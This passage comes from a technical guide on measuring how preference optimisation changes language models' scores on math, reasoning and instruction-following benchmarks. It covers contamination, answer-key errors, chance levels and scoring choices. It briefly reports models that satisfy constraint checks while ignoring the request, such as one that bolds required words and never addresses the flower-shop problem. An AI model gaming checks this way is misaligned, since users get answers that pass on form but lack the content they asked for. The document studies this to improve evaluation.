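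Errors in the answer key also limit how high a model can score. For GSM8K-Platinum (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues ran several strong models on the GSM8K test set and inspected the 219 problems on which any model disagreed with the key. They removed 110 as ambiguous or faulty, corrected the answers to 10, and kept the other 99 unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had each made 45 errors on the original set, but on the corrected set Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. The faulty problems had obscured a clear difference between two models near the maximum score. A few faulty problems hardly matter for a model scoring 50%, since they affect its scores before and after training about equally.

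### The MATH-500 leak in Qwen models

A well-documented recent case of contamination came to light when Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025). The model's MATH-500 score rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards barely improved models from other families.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest of the question word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems that appeared after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's completion rate dropped to zero. When the team trained it on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards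 improved its performance.

Shao and colleagues offer another explanation for their result. Qwen's math models often write small programs as part of their solutions, and training with random rewards made them do so more often, which improved accuracy. The two explanations could both be true. Completing half the questions word for word is very strong evidence that the model had been trained on them, but it doesn't show how many the model could solve only because of that training.

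Many studies of preference optimisation use Qwen2.5 models, including those by Lu and colleagues and by Li. Comparing scores before and after tuning doesn't remove the effect of leaked MATH-500 text, because both models had that text in their pre-training data. The tuned model may recall it more readily, which would look like a gain in ability, or adopt a new style of answering that makes recall less likely, which would lower the score without any loss of skill. A gain on MATH-500 in these models needs support from results on problems that can't have been in their training data.

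Preference data can also leak test problems into training. Developers often take prompts from large public collections that include rewritten versions of GSM8K and MATH problems. The set that Lu and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning draws on the training problems of both benchmarks, which is legitimate, but these closely resemble the test problems. Before training, it makes sense to search the preference prompts for long word sequences that also occur in the test questions. This search will miss rewritten problems, so the newer test sets are still necessary.

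### Choosing a test for small and frontier models

GSM8K is still a good first test for a small model that solves about half of its problems. It has enough problems to show moderate changes, and the model's score has room to rise or fall. Using the corrected answers of GSM8K-Platinum takes no extra work. MATH-500 should be run as well, since Lu and colleagues found small changes in opposite directions on the two tests. For Qwen2.5 models, newer problems should replace MATH-500 or at least be used alongside it. AIME is usually too hard for small models of this kind, and going from one solved problem to two is very weak evidence of improvement.

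Once a model scores above 90% on GSM8K, evaluators should give more weight to MATH and to AIME with at least 16 attempts per problem. For example, preference optimisation clearly raised the Olmo 3 Think model's score on AIME but barely raised its score on MATH.

For a frontier model, GSM8K and MATH-500 are useful only for detecting large losses of accuracy. A fall of several points would be a sign of serious damage or a fault in the test setup, but a stable score would mean little. AIME 2025 now has much the same limitation. To find out whether preference optimisation improved such a model, evaluators need problems that it still fails about half the time and that appeared after its training data ended. Problems from the latest contests meet the second condition for a few months at most. Harder collections with private answers stay useful for longer, but many have few problems, so the model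 needs to attempt each problem several times.

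## Hard reasoning tasks beyond math

Preference optimisation can affect how a model handles logic, dates or sarcasm without changing its math score. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks with 6,511 questions, was the usual test of these abilities for several years. It is now too easy for the strongest models but still informative for smaller ones, and results from newer tests can be read in the same way.

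### How BIG-Bench Hard works

Suzgun, Scales and colleagues created BBH in 2022 by selecting tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks written by some 450 researchers. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks or fewer than 103 examples, tasks without scores from human raters, and tasks that a program couldn't mark by multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. BBH therefore contains tasks that were hard for models in 2022, some of which are easy for people.

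In Boolean Expressions, the model works out whether a logical formula is true. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, several people swap objects or dance partners a few times, and the model says who ends up with what. In Web of Lies, each person claims that another lies or tells the truth, and the model decides whether the last person is truthful.

Here is an invented item in the style of the first task, with the kind of reasoning a model writes:

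> **Item:** not ( True and not False ) or False is
>
> **Reasoning:** Inside the brackets, "not False" is True, and "True and True" is True. That leaves "not True or False". "Not True" is False, and "False or False" is False. So the answer is False.

In the original BBH setup, the prompt for each task begins with three worked examples, each containing a question, written reasoning and a final answer in the required form. The marking program extracts the model's final answer and checks whether it exactly matches the key. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gave no examples and used a more flexible search for the answer, so their BBH scores aren't comparable with scores from the original setup.

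Worked examples can help a model even when their reasoning is invalid. Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the published examples for at least three tasks, including one that multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123. They then rewrote all the examples so that the reasoning was invalid but the answers were still right. With these examples, Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on code, scored almost as well on average as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. This is one old model, but the result suggests that examples help mainly by getting a model to write out steps and finish in the expected form. Preference optimisation may teach the same thing, in which case a gain measured without examples could shrink or vanish once both models being compared get them.

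### Chance levels

Many of the tasks offer a fixed set of answers, so a model that guesses still scores points. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists the number of options for 19 of the tasks. Eight have only two, such as true or false, so chance is 50%, while Reasoning about Colored Objects has up to 18. The average chance level is about 30% for these 19 tasks and roughly 25% for all 23, because some of the others (such as sorting words) have no options to guess from.

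If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$
s = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s-c}{1-c}
$$

If a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, a score of 60% means $k$ = 20% on a two-option task and 52% on a six-option task. Guessing also makes losses from training look smaller. If training makes a model unable to answer a tenth of the questions, its score falls by 10 points on a task without options but by only 5 on a two-option task.

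### Reading the average task by task

A single BBH average can stay level while the model gets better at logic and worse at sarcasm. The average also depends on how the software weights the tasks. Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects each have 750 questions across three sizes. Together they make up 9% of an average over the 23 tasks but 23% of an average over questions, so a model that improved only on these two would show a much larger gain when the average is taken over questions.

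The per-task scores are more informative but much noisier. A task with 250 questions and 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the scores before and after training varied independently, their difference would have a standard error of about 4.1 points, and about three of the 23 tasks would change by 6 points or more even if training had no effect. Both models answer the same questions, which cancels some of this noise, but one or two changes of that size still aren't worth explaining.

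A pattern across several related tasks is better evidence. The following numbers are invented, and each pair shows the SFT checkpoint first and the preference-optimised model second:

| Task | Required answer | Accuracy | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions | True or False | 86% → 71% | 1% → 17% |
| Navigate | Yes or No | 82% → 68% | 1% → 16% |
| Date Understanding | option letter | 74% → 76% | 1% → 1% |
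| Tracking Shuffled Objects | option letter | 70% → 73% | 1% → 2% |

The average falls from 78% to 72%, but the whole loss comes from the two tasks that require a bare label, where the scoring program often finds no answer. The tuned model probably ends with something like "So the expression turns out to be false!", which exact matching rejects. Marking the same texts with a more flexible rule would show whether the model's reasoning got worse or only its answer format changed.

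If the losses are on tasks with many steps, such as shuffled objects and multi-step arithmetic, the model may have started to skip steps or run into the length limit. If accuracy on several yes-or-no tasks drifts towards 50%, it's worth counting how often the model says "yes", because a model that has learned to be agreeable may say it regardless of the question. It is best to write down the groups of tasks before looking at the scores, because with 23 tasks it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that seems to explain the changes.

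### Saturation and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BBH, and developers had largely stopped reporting it for their newest models. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) also point to shortcuts in the benchmark. For example, in the geometric shapes task, a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) with a harder one in a similar area. Each task was made harder until two reference models both scored below 70%. For Boolean Expressions, longer formulas made no difference, because the reference model wrote a line of Python that evaluated the formula directly. BBEH therefore replaces some of the "True" terms with true sentences, such as one about the capital of Canada. Inputs in BBEH are about six times as long as in BBH, and the same model's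 answers are about seven times as long.

The main BBEH score is a harmonic mean over the tasks, with 1 added to each accuracy $a_i$ (in per cent) so that a zero doesn't break the formula:

$$
H = \frac{23}{\sum_{i=1}^{23} \frac{1}{a_i + 1}}
$$

The harmonic mean penalises a model for failing any task completely. This is intentional, since Kazemi and colleagues want to reward ability across all the tasks, but it can badly distort a before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, had a plain average of about 35% over the tasks, against 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its harmonic mean was lower, 6.8 against 9.8, largely because it scored zero on two tasks. If R1 had got 10 of the 200 questions right on each of those two, its harmonic mean would have doubled to about 13.5.

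Zero scores on individual tasks often have little to do with reasoning. When Kazemi and colleagues checked scores below chance, they mostly found answers that had degenerated before reaching a conclusion. A training method that lengthens answers could easily cause this on a few tasks and sharply lower the harmonic mean. The average over all questions, which they also report, is safer for comparing two checkpoints.

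BBEH's results also show how much the gap between two models can vary by task. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 90.0% on counting objects, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o. Both scored 54.0% on causal understanding, and o3-mini did worse on recognising sarcasm, with 24.0% against 38.5%. An average would show a large improvement in "reasoning" but hide that it was mostly on formal problems.

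### Other successors

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the 2023 paper, experts in the relevant field got about 65% right, and skilled people from other fields got about 34%, even with web access. MMLU-Pro (2024) is a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. In its paper, written reasoning helped much more than on the original MMLU, so models should be given room to reason. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and what they drink. The usual score counts a puzzle only if the whole grid is right, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

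Humanity's Last Exam (2025) has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, on subjects ranging from ancient languages to abstract algebra. Most need a short written answer, which a judge model compares with the answer key. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that about 29% of the reference answers in chemistry and biology conflicted with published evidence, though the exam's organisers put the error rate lower.

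In February 2026, Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest part of GPQA and 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Newer models have come out since, so the top score on the exam is probably higher now.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Where it still separates models |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | about 25% | models up to about 30 billion parameters that answer without long reasoning |
| BBEH | 8% (over all questions) | large open models and reasoning models; small models are close to chance |
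| GPQA | 25% | from about 7 billion parameters to just below the frontier |
| MMLU-Pro | a little over 10% | small and medium models |
| ZebraLogic | close to 0% | reasoning models of about 7 to 30 billion parameters |
| Humanity's Last Exam | low | frontier models |

Model size alone is a rough guide to how difficult a test will be, because a test can be too easy for a small model that reasons at length but still hard for a larger model that answers directly. In the Olmo 3 report, reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 73.5% and 86.8% on BBH but between 22.4% and 91.2% on ZebraLogic.

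Part of that wider spread may be due to format, because the same test suite requires ZebraLogic answers in JSON. OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B, which had the lowest ZebraLogic score, reached 81.3% on BBH but only 42.5% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. It may therefore have solved many more puzzles than its score indicates but failed to give the answers in the required format.

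### What DPO did to these scores

The Olmo 3 results again give the clearest before-and-after comparison. The table shows BBH scores after SFT and after DPO, and the change in points on three other tests. AGIEval consists of questions from human entrance and qualification exams.

| Model | BBH: SFT | BBH: DPO | ZebraLogic | GPQA | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 84.1 | 83.7 | +2.7 | +2.8 | +1.9 |
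| 32B Think | 88.8 | 89.1 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| 7B Instruct | 51.0 | 69.3 | +10.4 | +7.9 | +4.8 |
| 32B Instruct | 69.0 | 82.1 | +20.5 | +6.6 | +7.7 |

DPO had no clear effect on the Think models' BBH scores, which vary by about 0.4 points from run to run. It raised the scores of the Instruct models, which answer directly, by 13 and 18 points. The Think models already scored near the top of BBH, which explains some but not all of this difference. On ZebraLogic, the 7B Think model gained only 2.7 points, even though it started at 57.9% and could have improved much more. The models that gained more had not yet learned to reason at length, but the Think and Instruct models also differ in their training data.

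*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reported much smaller gains. It trained the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, an older model from the same institute, on five existing preference datasets. The BBH score started at 38.9% and ended between 38.2% and 39.7%. Training on three new mixtures of the same kind of data brought the score to between 40.5% and 41.1%. The GPQA score started at 27.1%, barely above chance, and never passed 30%.

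These scores use the setup of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Kearns explains that the leaderboard scores BBH by which option letter the model gives the highest probability, which can miss gains in written reasoning. Still, in *Fixing It in Post* (2025), which also uses leaderboard tests, DPO notably improved Llama 3.1 8B's scores on all the reasoning benchmarks after SFT on either of two public datasets.

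Some of the older null results come from tests that were unlikely to detect a change. Saeidi and colleagues included three BIG-Bench tasks in their study of Mistral 7B. On Formal Fallacies, where the model decides whether an argument is valid, the instruction-tuned version scored 50.7% after SFT and 51.1% after DPO. Chance is 50%, so the model couldn't do the task before or after DPO. On Causal Judgment, the score fell from 60.0% to 59.5%, a difference of one question if the task has about 190.

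Preference pairs about math can also help on other subjects. Lee and colleagues tested their Nemotron model on MMLU-Pro and on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems from math, physics and engineering. Every set of math pairs matched or improved on the starting model's average, whatever the correctness labels. Training on pairs with an incorrect rejected solution gave slightly higher averages (57.3% and 57.1%) than training on pairs with a correct one (56.7% and 56.6%). Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers better than learning to imitate good solutions, but a gap of about half a point is too small to establish that.

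### Better reasoning, longer reasoning or better format

A model may score higher after DPO because it reasons better, because it reasons for longer, or because the marking program can now parse its answers. These explanations lead to different predictions, so an evaluator can test each one separately.

Format is the easiest explanation to check for a gain over the SFT checkpoint. If flexible marking of the same texts removes the gain, or if the gain matches the drop in "no answer found", the SFT checkpoint was already producing correct answers but not in the expected format. For ZebraLogic, the check is to ask for the solution in plain text as well as in JSON.

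To control for length, the evaluator asks the SFT checkpoint to work step by step, or adds worked examples with long reasoning, until its answers are about as long as the tuned model's. If it then scores as well, DPO has mostly changed how much the model writes by default. That still helps users who don't write elaborate prompts, but it is a weaker claim than saying that DPO improved reasoning. Comparing only answers that happen to be the same length doesn't work, because models write more on harder questions, so the two groups would contain different questions.

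Another option is to run both models with several token limits and plot accuracy against the number of tokens used. A model that reasons better should be more accurate at the same number of tokens. For the Olmo 3 Instruct models, the benchmark scores alone can't show whether the gains come from better reasoning or longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the preference data to encourage concise answers, which is some evidence against length as the only explanation, but the tuned models may still write more than the SFT checkpoint, which answers very directly.

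A model that reasons better after preference optimisation may have learned to solve new problems, or it may only solve more consistently the problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator runs each model several times on every problem and counts the problems it solves at least once and those it solves every time. The tasks should not have a short list of options, because a model that guesses at random on a two-option task gets at least one of four attempts right 94% of the time.

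*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared models after SFT and after DPO on formal reasoning problems whose solutions a logic solver can check. At 4 billion parameters, both models solved 7,213 of the same problems. The DPO model also solved 25 that the SFT model never did, but never solved 8 that the SFT model did. DPO's gains in reliability and reasoning quality were more consistent, so here it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

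The Olmo 3 results, by contrast, are fairly good evidence that DPO extended what the model could solve. With 32 attempts per AIME problem, the Think model after DPO solved more problems at least once than the SFT checkpoint did, even though its outputs were less varied, which would normally make repeated attempts less productive. This evidence comes from 60 math contest problems, though, and showing that the result holds for logic puzzles or science questions would require the same count there.

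## Instructions whose fulfilment a program can check

Researchers call an instruction verifiable if a short program can check whether an answer follows it, without rating the text. Examples include word limits, required keywords and a fixed number of bullet points.

### How IFEval works

The standard test of such instructions is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction, which cover length, keywords, letter case, punctuation, the language of the answer, format (such as JSON or bullet points), required elements (such as a postscript), fixed openings or endings, and combinations such as repeating the request before answering it.

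Zhou and colleagues started from simple requests and added one to three randomly chosen instructions to each. They used a language model to remove illogical prompts, such as one that demands five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the rest. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the rewording, a model could score well even if it knew only one wording of an instruction.

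In an invented example, a prompt asks the model to explain how rain forms in at most 15 words and to include the word "cycle". The model writes two lines:

> Here is the water cycle:
>
> Water rises from the sea by evaporation, cools into clouds and falls as rain.

To check the word limit, the program splits the text into words and counts them. It finds 19, which is over the limit of 15, so the answer fails this instruction. To check the keyword, the program searches the text for "cycle", ignoring capitals, and finds it in the first line. The answer therefore meets one of the two instructions. Even these simple checks depend on small decisions. The program needs a rule for whether "well-known" is one word or two, and a plain search for "cycle" would also accept "bicycle".

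### Four scores from the same answers

For the strict score, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also checks versions with the bold and italic marks removed, the first line removed, the last line removed, and every combination of these changes. An instruction counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This keeps an otherwise good answer from failing because it opens with "Sure, here it is:".

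The answer about rain passes under loose marking. Without its first line it has 14 words, which is within the limit, and the full text contains the keyword. No single version meets both instructions, but the program checks each one separately and counts both as met. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose marking can accept answers that break a word limit, so they treat it as a supplement to the strict score.

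Both kinds of marking give a score by prompt and a score by instruction. If prompt $i$ contains $n_i$ instructions and the answer meets $s_i$ of them, then over $N$ prompts

$$
\text{by prompt} = \frac{\#\{i : s_i = n_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{by instruction} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}
$$

Suppose a model meets two of the three instructions in one prompt and the only instruction in another. It scores 50% by prompt, because it fully satisfied one of the two prompts, and 75% by instruction, because it met three of the four instructions.

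The choice of score matters a lot. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by prompt with strict marking and 85.4% by instruction with loose marking. For PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, the same two scores were 43.1% and 59.1%. Papers often call any of the four scores "the IFEval score", so numbers from different papers are rarely comparable. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both strict scores, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, and Curci and colleagues use the most lenient, by instruction with loose marking.

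### Correct form, useless content

One IFEval prompt is a request for the builder, location and year of the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit. The published example answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, but "I don't know" would also pass, as would a short answer with all three details wrong.

An answer can also meet stricter requirements and still be false. Suppose a prompt requests facts about chlorophyll in exactly three bullet points, with the word "chlorophyll" and no commas. An answer with the points "Chlorophyll is a metal", "It contains no carbon" and "It absorbs no light" would pass every check.

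Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) show a real output of this kind in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The prompt combined a math problem about the price that maximises a flower shop's profit with requirements for at least 972 words, four keywords, at least five uses of the word "interview" and at least six highlighted passages. A model trained too heavily on such constraints repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and never mentioned the flower shop.

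Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, tried to measure how closely a model's compliance with a constraint is related to the accuracy of its content. Baxi asked nine models to explain concepts such as recursion and photosynthesis in exactly 35 words, and three judge models rated the word count and the explanation separately. The two ratings correlated at only 0.19, and Baxi concludes that they are independent.

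The data are too weak for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.40, so a moderate link is still possible. The judges also agreed poorly on which explanations were correct (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero. The preprint gives the number of experiments as 72 in some places and 81 in others, and its lists of models don't match. In what Baxi calls an RLHF ablation, 57 of 72 trials got full marks for the word count once the system prompt no longer asked for "comprehensive" and "detailed" replies. That experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference training. Scoring form and content separately is still a good idea, because an answer can pass on one and fail on the other.

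### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models so heavily on IFEval's 25 types of instruction that the scores no longer reflected a general skill, and they built IFBench to test this.

IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. Some constraints could come from a real user, such as a request for a table with tabs between the columns and quotation marks around every field. Others are more like puzzles, such as requiring the answer to contain ten palindromes, have two statements for every question, or start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Most prompts combine a constraint with a real user's request from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used only requests missing from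 the public version of WildChat, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. People checked that each constraint suited its request.

Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to overfitting, but the gap alone doesn't prove this, because they deliberately looked for difficult constraints. Ten palindromes are harder to write than a paragraph without commas, however a model was trained.

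Their training experiments, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for meeting constraints, are better evidence. The training constraints included 29 new types that appear in neither benchmark, plus a varying number of IFEval's types. Including all of IFEval's types gave the best IFEval score, but the number included made much less difference to the IFBench score.

Even the numbers in the training instructions affected the scores. In one experiment, a model trained with limits from a different range than the test's, for example 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, scored consistently lower on IFEval than one trained with the matching range. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the matching range and often better. The choice of range would presumably have less effect on a model that had simply learned to count sentences.

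### The price of training on constraints

The table shows Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, at three stages. AlpacaEval 2 is the judged test of everyday requests.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After DPO and training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

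Training on constraints raised the model's IFBench score by 19 points. None of IFBench's constraint types were in the training data, so what the model learned generalised to new types. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, where accuracy rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. But the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, more than half of what DPO had added.

Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, but showed it the prompts without their constraints. The answers the trained model gave before constraint training got higher ratings than those it gave afterward. This comparison is a little unfair because a judge that isn't shown a constraint will mark down any oddity the constraint caused. For example, a recipe that never repeats a word reads strangely even when the user asked for that. AlpacaEval 2 provides firmer evidence because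 it uses ordinary requests.

As a remedy, the researchers added a second reward for answers that a general reward model rated highly. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 and IFEval stayed at 86.1, but IFBench dropped to 30. The researchers describe the loss in instruction following as slight. That is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the model lost about three quarters of its gain from constraint training.

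A model can score high on both benchmarks and still do badly on other benchmarks. When the same constraint training started from the pre-trained Qwen2.5 7B, with no SFT or DPO first, the resulting model scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, the latter higher than any model in the table. But it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K, largely because it lacked other post-training.

### Other ways to vary the instructions

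Several recent tests vary something other than the type of constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measures how often a model obeys each constraint, each pair of constraints, and constraints at each position in a list. Results for pairs can reveal conflicts that the average hides. If a model meets 80% of word limits and 80% of bullet counts independently, it should meet both 64% of the time. A much lower rate would suggest that the model breaks one constraint to satisfy the other.

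*Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that go against habits from training. Preference optimisation creates such habits. For example, a model that has learned to prefer tidy lists might struggle to write plain paragraphs on request. The same paper describes M-IFEval, which extends IFEval to French, Japanese and Spanish.

Evaluators can also reword IFEval's prompts or change the numbers in them. This takes less work than rewriting a math benchmark, because they only have to give the checking program the new limit or keyword, not recompute an answer key. A gain that disappears when "at most 100 words" becomes "keep it to 85 words or fewer" was probably specific to the benchmark's phrasing or numbers.

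### How DPO moves the scores

Training on general preference data usually raises IFEval scores, but the size of the gain varies greatly. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraFeedback and reported all four IFEval scores. They tested DPO, DPO with a supervised term, DPOP, and their own method, BDPO. DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was at the start of training. BDPO limits how far the loss can fall just from making the rejected answer less probable.

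| Training | By prompt, strict | By prompt, loose | By instruction, strict | By instruction, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.45 | 18.11 | 27.58 | 29.98 |
| DPO | 18.67 | 20.33 | 30.46 | 31.53 |
| DPO with supervised term | 19.78 | 21.07 | 30.58 | 32.37 |
| DPOP | 20.14 | 21.44 | 31.41 | 32.85 |
| BDPO | 21.26 | 22.37 | 31.89 | 33.09 |

All three variants protect the chosen answer's probability, and all three beat DPO here, which fits the idea that likelihood displacement does some harm. But the differences are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. With strict marking, DPO satisfied 12 more of the 541 prompts than SFT did, and BDPO satisfied 14 more than DPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, BDPO again came first, but DPOP's average fell slightly below DPO's. Cho and colleagues give no SFT score for that model, so we can't tell whether DPO helped.

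Curci and colleagues reported larger gains in their experiments, which used a collection of prompts that includes many about following instructions. The table shows the change in IFEval score for the four models they trained on three kinds of pairs.

| Model | Before DPO | Many models, ranked by a judge | Two models (average of five combinations) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.17 | +9.23 | +2.30 | +6.36 |
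| Gemma2-2B | 67.87 | +12.11 | +2.66 | +8.63 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.53 | +13.67 | −0.05 | +9.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.75 | +3.12 | +0.96 | +2.28 |

Every model gained about 70% as much from answers written by nine models, with no judge, as it did from judge-ranked data. Variety among those nine models therefore seems to matter more than having a judge compare each pair. However, the researchers decided which of the nine would supply the chosen answers partly by their IFEval scores, so the test slightly influenced the data.

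Training on pairs from two models gave the worst IFEval scores even though reward accuracy during training was about 27% higher, another case in which the training curves were misleading. Answer length may be part of the reason. In pairs from two Qwen3 models, the chosen answer was longer over 80% of the time. Pairs from the 32- and 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models had no such bias, and they raised IFEval scores by 2.3 to 5.8 points for the four models in the table. But the same pairs slightly lowered the score of a fifth model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, so length can't be the whole explanation.

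The Olmo 3 Think model lost a little on IFEval after DPO with pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, pairs from those two models changed IFEval scores by between −0.8 and +1.1 points across five models, so a flat or slightly negative result is about what one would expect.

### Pairs that reward obedience

Pyatkin and colleagues got higher scores on IFEval and IFBench with reinforcement learning than with DPO, even though every chosen answer in the DPO pairs met all the constraints in its prompt. The prompts contained up to five constraints, five models wrote the answers, and each rejected answer broke at least one constraint. Starting from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, DPO reached 76.9% on IFEval and 25.2% on IFBench, while reinforcement learning on the same prompts reached 85.8% and 28.6%. Starting from the checkpoint after DPO, a second round of DPO reached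 79.7% and 29.3%, while reinforcement learning reached 89.7% and 30.6%.

Reinforcement learning scored 9 or 10 points higher than DPO on familiar constraints but only 1 to 3 points higher on unfamiliar ones. DPO likely did worse in part because it needs at least one fully correct answer to build a preference pair. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with a single constraint and only 2% for prompts with five. The pairs therefore came mostly from easy prompts, while reinforcement learning could also use the hard ones.

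### Constraint drift

Ordinary preference data does not guarantee that the chosen answer followed the instructions. A rater may choose an answer that broke the word limit because they liked its detail. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to test a compliance checker on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with one answer marked as better for the given instruction. The researchers abandoned the attempt because preference did not indicate whether an answer followed the instructions.

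Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, analyse how such data affects a model. They give each answer a cost, such as its length, or 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. They call a pair a conflict pair if the chosen answer has the higher cost, and a matching pair otherwise. DPO makes the model favour the chosen answer in both cases, so conflict pairs push the expected cost up and matching pairs push it down. When the upward push is stronger, the cost rises during training, which they call constraint drift.

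They estimate the balance before training from the difference in cost $\Delta c$ between the two answers in each pair:

$$
\rho = \frac{\sum_{\text{matching}} |\Delta c|}{\sum_{\text{conflict}} \Delta c}
$$

A value below 1 predicts drift. At the start, the reward margin is zero for every pair, so DPO weights all pairs equally and the formula needs no gradients. The formula assumes that a given difference in cost has about the same effect in both kinds of pair.

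In an invented dataset of ten pairs, the chosen answer is 100 words longer in six pairs and 75 words shorter in four. The ratio is 300/600 = 0.5, so answers should get longer. If the chosen answers in those four pairs were 200 words shorter instead of 75, the ratio would be 800/600, about 1.33, and the estimate would predict no drift even though most pairs would still be in conflict.

Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets. The ratio was below 1 for five of them, and DPO raised the cost on all five. On the sixth, a safety dataset with only 2.5% conflict pairs, the cost barely changed. In HelpSteer2, a set of helpfulness ratings, the longer answer was chosen in 57% of pairs. DPO raised the expected length from 1,227 to 1,247 characters, while removing all conflict pairs lowered it to 1,182. However, with those pairs removed, the model learned much less of the preference that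 the data was meant to teach.

They also propose CoDPO, a corrected version of DPO that gives conflict pairs less weight. Its benefit on HelpSteer2 is hard to judge because one table gives plain DPO a drift of 20 characters and another gives 59. CoDPO's drift is 18.7 characters, which is far below the second figure but only slightly below the first.

A more basic limitation is that Liu and Yan calculated all these figures from the probabilities the model assigns to the two stored answers. They didn't measure the length of new answers or run IFEval, so the experiments don't show that a drifting model breaks more word limits. A rise of 20 characters is also small, at under 2%.

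The ratio is still an easily computed warning sign. For a checkable instruction, the penalty can be 1 if an answer breaks it and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio is then the number of pairs in which only the rejected answer breaks the instruction, divided by the number in which only the chosen answer does. If those counts are 120 and 240, the ratio is 0.5, and scores on that type of instruction are likely to be worse.

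### When to believe a rise in IFEval

The first scores to examine are those for each type of instruction, with minimum and maximum lengths scored separately. A model that has learned to write longer answers will meet a 300-word minimum more often and a 100-word maximum less often. If the whole gain comes from minimums, the model has become wordier but no better at following instructions. If the strict score rises but the loose score does not, the model may just have stopped adding an opening remark or bold text.

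If the training data contains IFEval's own types of instruction, a higher IFEval score shows little more than improvement on those types. A rise on IFBench is then the important evidence, although IFBench has only 300 prompts, so a change of 2 points can come from just six answers. Someone also has to check the content of the answers, by reading a sample of those that pass and by comparing open-ended answers from both models.

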